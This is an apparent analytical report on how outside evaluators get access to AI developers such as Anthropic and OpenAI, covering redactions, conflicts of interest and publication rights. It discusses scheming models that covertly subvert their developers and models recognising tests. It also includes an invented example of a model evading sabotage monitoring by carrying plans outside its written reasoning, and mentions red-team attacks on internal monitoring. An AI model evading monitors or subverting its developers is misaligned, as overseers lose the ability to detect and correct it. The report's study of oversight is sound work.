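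The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. These changes are harder to detect than redactions because they leave no gap in the text.

The researchers admitted that they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This affected their judgement as they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stood by their substantive claims and praised OpenAI for sharing so much data during a live investigation. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI had let them in voluntarily and the next developer might not, but it gives readers reason to trust the report's tone less than its facts.

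One critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating air crashes has, imposed by law if necessary. The researchers' account supports part of this criticism, since OpenAI controlled the scope and could redact the findings. But OpenAI answered the complaints about missing transcripts, and the published report criticises how OpenAI's agents behaved. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which the researchers had not seen beforehand and did not verify.

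### An assessment with most of its evidence redacted

METR studied Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

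METR used that right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Despite the redactions, METR could still publish its estimate that scores on a set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions limited how precisely METR could discuss the acceleration. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks,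 which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* called this removal unfortunate.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

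The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, but it would justify withholding much the same facts as the commercial one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had an obvious interest in keeping its methods from competitors. An outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for safety alone.

The redaction right did not give Anthropic control over METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed. Readers can see where METR and Anthropic differ, but they often lack the evidence to decide who is right.

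### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has also had incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company promised METR all the transcripts and the ability to run the models and collect their answers, according to Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line*. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the review as still at the planning stage.

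Anthropic later announced that it had signed an eight-week agreement with METR, which the two sides can extend. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

On paper, METR has better access at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. In the Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, METR could not query the main model, and the scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Transcripts from other periods should help METR answer that question about Claude.

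The inquiry's eight weeks could not have ended before late October, and no report from it is publicly known. The study of Anthropic's research that METR published in November was separate. An extension, a long argument over redactions or the size of the task could explain a delay. Because Anthropic announced the inquiry, outsiders at least know that a report is due, which they would not know about a company that had silently left METR's pilot.

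## The evaluators' own standard: AEF-1 and the conditions for working inside a developer

METR negotiated its terms separately with each developer. Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The Forum's standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each report. In September 2026 the Forum added a public letter with conditions for embedded evaluators. Both documents are voluntary and depend on the evaluator first gaining access to the developer.

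### A checklist that comes with the report

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It groups its commitments under the standard into five areas: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

AEF-1 bars some of an evaluator's ties and only requires disclosure of others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider" (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and a checklist question asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A developer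 that controlled its evaluator would therefore breach the standard, but if a competitor owned shares in the evaluator, the evaluator would only have to disclose it.

METR and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, have also used AEF-1. A reader can compare the completed checklist with the report and complain if they don't match. This is a useful check on a finished evaluation, but because the checklist comes with a report, it cannot record an engagement that never produced one. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem because the inspection goes ahead without the observer, so there is always a report that can record the refusal. The quoted clauses also concern ties and control, so a reader would not learn from them that the developer had rejected one member of the evaluator's team and accepted a colleague instead.

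### What SecureBio promises to disclose

SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. Its reports list the versions it tested and how long it had access. SecureBio promises to state in the public report if it believes its access was too limited to assess something relevant, and how that is likely to affect its judgement of the risk.

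Suppose a developer supplies only the filtered version of its model, which answers six of SecureBio's 300 dangerous biology questions, or 2% (the numbers are invented). SecureBio would report the result and state that the filters were on. If it thought the filters left the model's underlying abilities unclear, it would have to say that too.

SecureBio has publicly committed to requesting the unfiltered version in every assessment, but it does not promise to report when a developer refuses. If a report does not list an unfiltered version, readers can infer that the developer probably declined to provide one, although a technical problem or late delivery could also explain the gap. A public commitment to request the same access from every developer therefore partly substitutes for a recorded refusal.

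Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for redaction. They may not use redaction to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio itself withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause biological harm. To decide what is too dangerous to publish, it uses a set of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. It states in its reports whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

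These terms are better for readers than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which let the developer remove any non-public fact. A developer could still describe an embarrassing test result as confidential, and SecureBio's principles do not name an outsider to settle such a dispute.

SecureBio also keeps information from developers. It holds back one set of tasks entirely and checks whether models do worse on it than on the tasks that others have seen. A much lower score on the held-back set would suggest that the model had learned the other tasks in training. For other private tests, SecureBio withholds the answers and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot target individual questions.

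The weakest part of SecureBio's principles is that they depend entirely on publication. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement "where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. It may also decline an evaluation if there is too little protection against harmful use of its tests, and it does not promise to announce that it has declined. If a model has no SecureBio report, readers cannot tell whether the developer refused, SecureBio refused, or neither approached the other.

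### The Forum's five conditions for embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company for months needs more than a model to query. On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and all signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

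1. Companies should rely on independent evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator's organisation, do other significant business with it, or make a reward depend on its findings.
2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to share where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
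3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, subject to a limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need some protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if they criticise the company.
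5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except where sensitive data belonging to customers or other third parties needs protection.

The third condition is the most relevant to refusals. An evaluator that is open about "the nature of their access" could report that it had asked for an incident log and the company had refused. But the letter does not expressly require a list of refused requests, and a company could argue that a general description is enough. The European AI Office's question is more precise because it explicitly covers access "granted and refused".

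The right to speak to the board would let an evaluator who was refused a log tell the directors within days, before any report appears. Auditors of company accounts can do this. It would help only if the directors were willing to overrule the managers, and the public might not hear about the dispute.

The letter permits redactions only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The list does not include embarrassment or commercial advantage in general. These limits probably would not have changed much in METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, because a lawyer could fit the company's commercial reasons under intellectual property and its safety reasons under public safety.

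The letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is critical. It calls for a "time-limited" redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely but would not restore the removed passages later.

### Access equal to that of senior staff

The fifth condition lets evaluators judge a refusal by comparing their access with that of employees who do similar work. The condition covers the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff responsible for comparable risk assessments, as well as private conversations with relevant employees. A company does not meet the condition if its own risk team can read the full training records and the evaluator gets a summary. The AI Act sets a similar standard for the Commission's powers.

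Giving evaluators the same access as the company's own staff helps little when the staff cannot use something either, as with the deactivated model in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's internals is another target for attackers. The letter allows redaction on security grounds, but its only exception to access covers data belonging to customers and other third parties. Evaluators would probably have to accept the same vetting and monitoring as senior staff, since otherwise they would have greater access than the employees they are compared with.

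The letter lets the company choose its evaluator and does not require it to explain why it rejected a qualified candidate. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On a plain reading, that partnership is the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the signatories wanted to exclude.

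### Checking a developer's own claims

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its launch could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a British evaluator, also gives three broader reasons for evaluators to work inside a company: a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, the danger often depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

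Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly. It covers only the danger that a model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point that borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

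A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The table pairs each claim with an invented example of a refusal that would leave it unverified.

| Claim | A refusal that would leave it unverified |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | The developer withholds the rules it used to score the model's work in training |
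| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The evaluator may run only the developer's own tests |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | The developer hands over logs from some teams only |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | The evaluator sees summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original text |

This method ties each refusal to a particular claim. Here, the missing logs mean that nobody outside the company has confirmed the third claim. If a report only included the missing logs in a general list of limitations, the reader would have to guess how much they mattered.

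An evaluator with partial access can disprove a claim more easily than confirm it. A single log of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, but confirming it would require all the logs. Suppose there were three attempts, each in a different log, and the evaluator received a random 40% of the logs. The chance of missing all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%. The evaluator couldn't calculate this chance if the developer had picked the logs, because the developer could have left out the incriminating ones. An honest evaluator would report what share of the logs it saw and who selected them.

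A developer could also make only claims that it knows it can support. Apollo's four-item list limits this tactic for subversion, but other risks, such as help with biological weapons, would need their own lists. Disclosure of limits also depends on the contract. OpenAI later agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work there, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

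### Grading an audit, and a common format for reports

The proposed AI Assurance Levels grade an audit as a whole, which some readers may prefer to a list of missing documents. They range from AAL-1, for audits of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, for continuous checks that should hold up even against deception. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, they describe how rigorous the resulting audit is.

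Under such a scheme, a refusal could lower the developer's grade. A company that wanted the highest level but allowed only a two-week visit could not plausibly claim continuous verification. A grade would be easier to compare than a list of limitations but less informative. Two companies could miss the same level, one because it withheld its training records and the other because its evaluator had too few staff.

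*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute and published on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED), proposes general reporting principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. It accepts that these groups disclose information differently because their positions and interests differ, and it aims to make their results easier to interpret and compare. Common reporting would make some gaps easier to notice. For example, if the developer's report described tests on five versions of a model and the outside evaluator's described two, a reader could ask about the other three.

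### Whether more access produces better evidence

Even full access does not guarantee a reliable finding. The AI companies and outside evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) agreed that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, said that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the results.

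This is a serious objection to treating employee-level access as proof of a sound evaluation. An evaluator could see everything, choose a poor test and confidently reach the wrong answer, and its checklist would still show that the company had cooperated.

But the objection applies more to artificial tests than to records. Logs of a company's internal AI use show what the models did at work, so an evaluator who reads them does not have to guess whether behaviour in a test would carry over. Outsiders cannot get these logs without deep access. However, the logs cover only the past, and a new model may behave differently. More access is therefore worth having even though it cannot settle whether a model is safe, and evaluators should report the weaknesses of their methods as carefully as the limits on their access.

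### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

The researcher Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 makes evaluations look more independent than they are. He first objects to its question about staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission.

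In one of his examples, a person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. In another, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist did not list the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question. But AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader, and a pending job offer would surely fall under it. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's report, which suggests that METR did tell its readers. But a general duty lets evaluators decide which of their own ties are relevant, and a specific question about the past four years would be harder to overlook. None of these ties shows that anyone softened a finding.

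His second objection is that section 2.2 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor, but doesn't bar the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

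The quoted wording supports this objection too. The omission is odd because the question about staff does mention competitors. The Forum's letter is stricter, since it opposes any frontier AI company owning or governing an embedded evaluator. It does not specify whether a small shareholding counts as ownership, so Goodfire's position under the letter would also be open to argument.

Bak-Coleman finds AEF-1 too lenient on family, friends and colleagues, and objects that it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also complains about its length, noting that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about a page. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, methods and publication. His objection that AEF-1 ignores established research on conflicts of interest is more substantial. By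 his count, about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work.

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Forum itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describing its members as closely tied to one another, to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI risk. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

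Some overlap between evaluators and AI companies is hard to avoid in a field this small, and a rule excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people able to do the work. But evaluators who write their own standard have an interest in setting one they can already meet. That is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to take over the rules on conflicts of interest.

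### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' desire for future access. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient with the developer this year, even if it takes no payment and has no friends at the company. METR has acknowledged a similar pressure in its own work.

Disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited back does little to help readers tell a frank evaluator from a timid one, because nearly every evaluator has that hope and nearly every report would include the same sentence. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

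The fourth condition in the Forum's letter partly addresses this. A company that ended an evaluator's access because of an unflattering report would be retaliating, which the signatories oppose. But the protections they spell out concern lawsuits and funding, and an evaluator with secure funding still can't do its work without access. The company could also let a contract expire without giving a reason, which would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of supplier.

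Longer contracts would weaken the incentive, because an evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish a critical report in the first year without losing its place, but the pressure would return as the contract neared its end. Admitting several evaluators, the second condition, would let readers compare one whose contract is about to expire with one that has just started. The most reliable remedy is to take the decision away from the developer, as happens under the EU's AI Act when the Commission appoints its own experts. The evaluator would still want to please whoever chose it, but that would no longer be the company it was checking.

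## Anthropic's three levels of outside access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that evaluators working inside the company could publish their key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Anthropic gave a team from METR most of that freedom. Evaluators who are new to the company still need its approval to publish, and Anthropic decides when that requirement ends.

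### The pledge and the negotiations

Amodei made the promise on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI agreed within days and said assessors should have "editorial independence".

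Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. These sources are anonymous, but Anthropic certainly had such power before. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was done under an older agreement that included a veto.

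The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the people told Reuters about two safeguards under discussion:

- The developer's employees would watch the embedded team as it worked.
- An evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

The first safeguard would make it harder for staff to speak frankly to evaluators. The second could cause problems in such a small field, especially if it applied to whole organisations. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. If the ban had covered whole organisations, METR might have had to choose between working with OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

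Anthropic replied that the report of significant control did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, which leaves open the possibility that it accurately described some. The company said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

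### Who is at each level

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. The three levels below are drawn from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

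| Level | Who is there | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | Nobody publicly named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

Neither Reuters nor Clubic says which level of access the consulting firm Accenture has. Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture probably starts at the first level.

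Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. First-level evaluators lack the freedom to publish. SecureBio has promised not to let developers use redaction to hide an unfavourable finding, but this promise helps little if Anthropic can withhold approval for the whole report. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If that review never appears, readers will not know whether Anthropic blocked it.

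### What METR's team may see

METR's six-member team has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

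Three categories are off limits:

- **Customer data.** The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators allows this exception too.
- **Legally privileged material**, such as confidential advice from lawyers. A company that shows legal advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. But a company could also misuse this exception by having its lawyers commission an investigation of an embarrassing incident. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.
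- **Model architecture**, the internal design of the models. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

The Forum's letter does not include the last two exceptions, so the arrangement does not meet the letter's standard of equal access if Anthropic's own risk assessors can see a model's architecture.

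Six people may also be too few for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff. He welcomes METR's access and thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable. Until it does, METR could help readers by listing what it had no time to examine as well as what Anthropic withheld, since its conclusions can't cover either.

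### What METR may publish

METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms are clearly better than the ones METR accepted earlier in the year, which let Anthropic redact any non-public fact. How much they improve METR's reports will depend on the categories, which Reuters, Infobae and Clubic do not list. The categories probably follow Anthropic's two reasons for secrecy, and the commercial one could be broad. Anthropic mentions computing power and training as sensitive subjects, and an assessment of how a model came to misbehave would be hard to write without discussing its training.

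METR's right to comment should discourage excessive redactions. METR used a similar right in March (METR, 2026), but readers could not check its judgement then and will not be able to in future. Even if METR objects to a redaction, the passage stays out of the report unless Anthropic changes its mind.

The terms also bar other METR staff from seeing the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the six evaluators cannot ask a colleague outside the team to check a calculation based on confidential data.

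### Whether METR or Anthropic could leave quietly

Most of what is known about the terms comes from Anthropic. METR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Its right to comment on redactions meets part of that proposal. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates had no post about the arrangement, but it also omitted the October proposals, so METR may have commented elsewhere.

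The published accounts of the terms do not mention an end date, a notice period, or a duty on either side to announce that the arrangement has ended. They mention enforceable agreements, which Clubic says bind the METR team. It is unclear whether METR could enforce anything in return, such as its access to Anthropic's systems.

In September, before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges objected that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had over it. That still appears to be true, and it is the weakest point of the comparison with banks, which Anthropic admits is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot make them leave. If Anthropic asked METR to leave, METR could probably say so publicly, since it is allowed to publish on the company's practices. The announcement also makes it harder for METR to leave unnoticed than during its pilot earlier in the year,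 because journalists can ask whether the team is still there.

A gradual loss of access would be easier to miss. Anthropic could answer fewer questions or require internal approval for more subjects while the six evaluators kept their desks. METR would need to regularly report what it had asked for and what it had received, so that readers could compare successive reports.

### How an evaluator moves up

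New evaluators start with less access and less freedom to publish because Anthropic first wants to see that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before it reached the third level. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

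Anthropic decides whether an evaluator moves up a level. The published accounts mention no outside body that could review these decisions and no fixed number of reviews after which an evaluator qualifies. Anthropic can also refuse an evaluator any access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision in September to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute caused concern inside the British government. The three levels would not have required Anthropic to explain that decision.

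A trial period for access makes sense because a developer that gives an untested organisation its most sensitive records cannot take them back if they leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Those reasons do not justify a veto over entire reports. A right to redact would be enough to stop a new evaluator from accidentally publishing a secret, and Anthropic could respond to technical mistakes by sending comments and publishing a reply. An approval right is also most harmful at this stage, because a new evaluator has a lot to gain from pleasing the company. Anthropic can block its report and then decides whether the evaluator deserves promotion. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators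 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

A promotion rule based only on security and competence would weaken this incentive. Anthropic could, for example, publish its criteria and commit to giving up its right of approval after two reviews without a leak, whatever the reviews concluded.

### The choice of Accenture

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business Accenture bought in 2026. The planned work includes simulating attacks on models, testing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Clubic. At the time of the announcement, the two sides were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

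Faculty's position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge of editorial freedom for embedded evaluators. Faculty is an embedded evaluator, but Anthropic told Reuters that it could approve reports by new evaluator firms, which seem to include Faculty.

Critics can raise two objections about conflicts of interest. The first is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this phase, although Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic answers that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Inspected parties also normally pay for company audits and for audits under the Digital Services Act, and a firm as large as Accenture can lose one client's fee more easily than a small evaluator can.

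The second objection is that the two companies' joint business group, which the Forum's letter appears to exclude, gives Accenture an interest in Claude's commercial success. A public fund for evaluations would not remove that interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust their findings, and that independence and transparency are critical, but he did not explain how Faculty would stay independent of its parent company's other business. Anthropic could answer part of the objection by giving Faculty the publication rights that METR has and disclosing how much the joint business is worth to Accenture.

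METR takes no payment for its assessments, but critics question its independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others point to the ties between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR came. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those companies' staff also work. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. METR also discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free model access and usage. These ties are weaker than a joint business, since METR's income does not depend on how well Claude sells.

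Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have its own commercial tie to disclose, because the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy it and AI developers are among Nvidia's main customers.

### A worked example: a risk hidden in the architecture

This example is invented. Anthropic's monitoring software reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of sabotage. METR's team stages 50 sabotage attempts with the current model, and the software catches 48. With a new model, it catches only 31. The team suspects a new component lets the model carry plans from one step to the next without writing them down.

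METR's team can see the test results, the monitoring records and the internal discussions about them. It cannot see the component's design, because architecture is off limits. Staff who know the design may not share it without internal approval, so METR has to argue that the stakes justify an exception. A rise in missed attempts from 4% to 38% is a strong argument, but Anthropic decides whether to grant the exception.

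| | Anthropic explains the component | Anthropic refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What METR knows | The monitoring has become much worse, and why | The monitoring has become much worse, but the cause is a guess |
| What METR may publish | The finding, and that it has confirmed the cause | The finding, its suspicion, and probably that Anthropic would not explain |
| What Anthropic can probably redact | The description of the component | Any part of the guess that gives away the design |
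| What readers learn | The risk is real and an outsider understands it | The risk is real, but no outsider knows whether a planned fix would work |

The table includes "probably" because the outcome depends on the redaction categories. Architecture almost certainly falls into one, since Anthropic withholds it even from METR's team. Anthropic might also want to remove the 38% figure, arguing that it would show attackers how weak the monitoring is. METR could still report a serious weakness in the monitoring and say whether it agreed with the redaction. If Anthropic had an approval right instead, it could block the whole finding.

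In both columns, other developers miss information about risks. If OpenAI were planning a similar component, it would not learn from METR's report that the component can defeat monitoring. METR staff who test OpenAI's monitoring could not warn OpenAI either, because they cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic would have to give the warning itself, which would reveal part of its design to a competitor.

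A risk that does not show up in the tests is harder to deal with. Here the team asked about the architecture because the software's results had become so much worse. If the staged attempts had not used the new component, the team would have had no reason to ask, and Anthropic would have had no request to refuse. The report would have listed architecture as off limits, but neither METR nor the report's readers would have known that this mattered.

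### What has come out since

By late November, METR's embedded team was not publicly known to have produced a report. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but its list of updates does not link either to the new arrangement. METR did the first review under the agreement with a veto. Its heavily redacted November study of Anthropic's research came under broader redaction rights, so it does not show how Anthropic will use the narrower categories.

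The lack of a report is not yet suspicious, because METR needed about 11 weeks for that study alone and less than six weeks had passed since the announcement. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but neither is known to have set a date, so outsiders cannot tell whether a report is late.

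## OpenAI's outside assessments and the dispute with Apollo Research

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit assessors from four outside organisations. At least two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, obtained the right to tell the public how OpenAI had limited their work. By early December Apollo's head of research was complaining publicly that OpenAI had read their agreement too narrowly.

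### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's earlier principles

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The phrase has no agreed definition. The closest thing to one is the AI Evaluator Forum's condition, published six days later, that evaluators should have the same access as senior staff.

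OpenAI's published principles were more modest. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. The company said these assessments also protect against blind spots and increase transparency. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also focuses on such claims. It recommends ways to design valid tests and notes that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots.

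Both documents define evaluations as tests of models. Such tests would not reveal other things an employee sees, such as colleagues arguing over a warning or skipping a safety check.

### Three dismissals in October

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to the blogger thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

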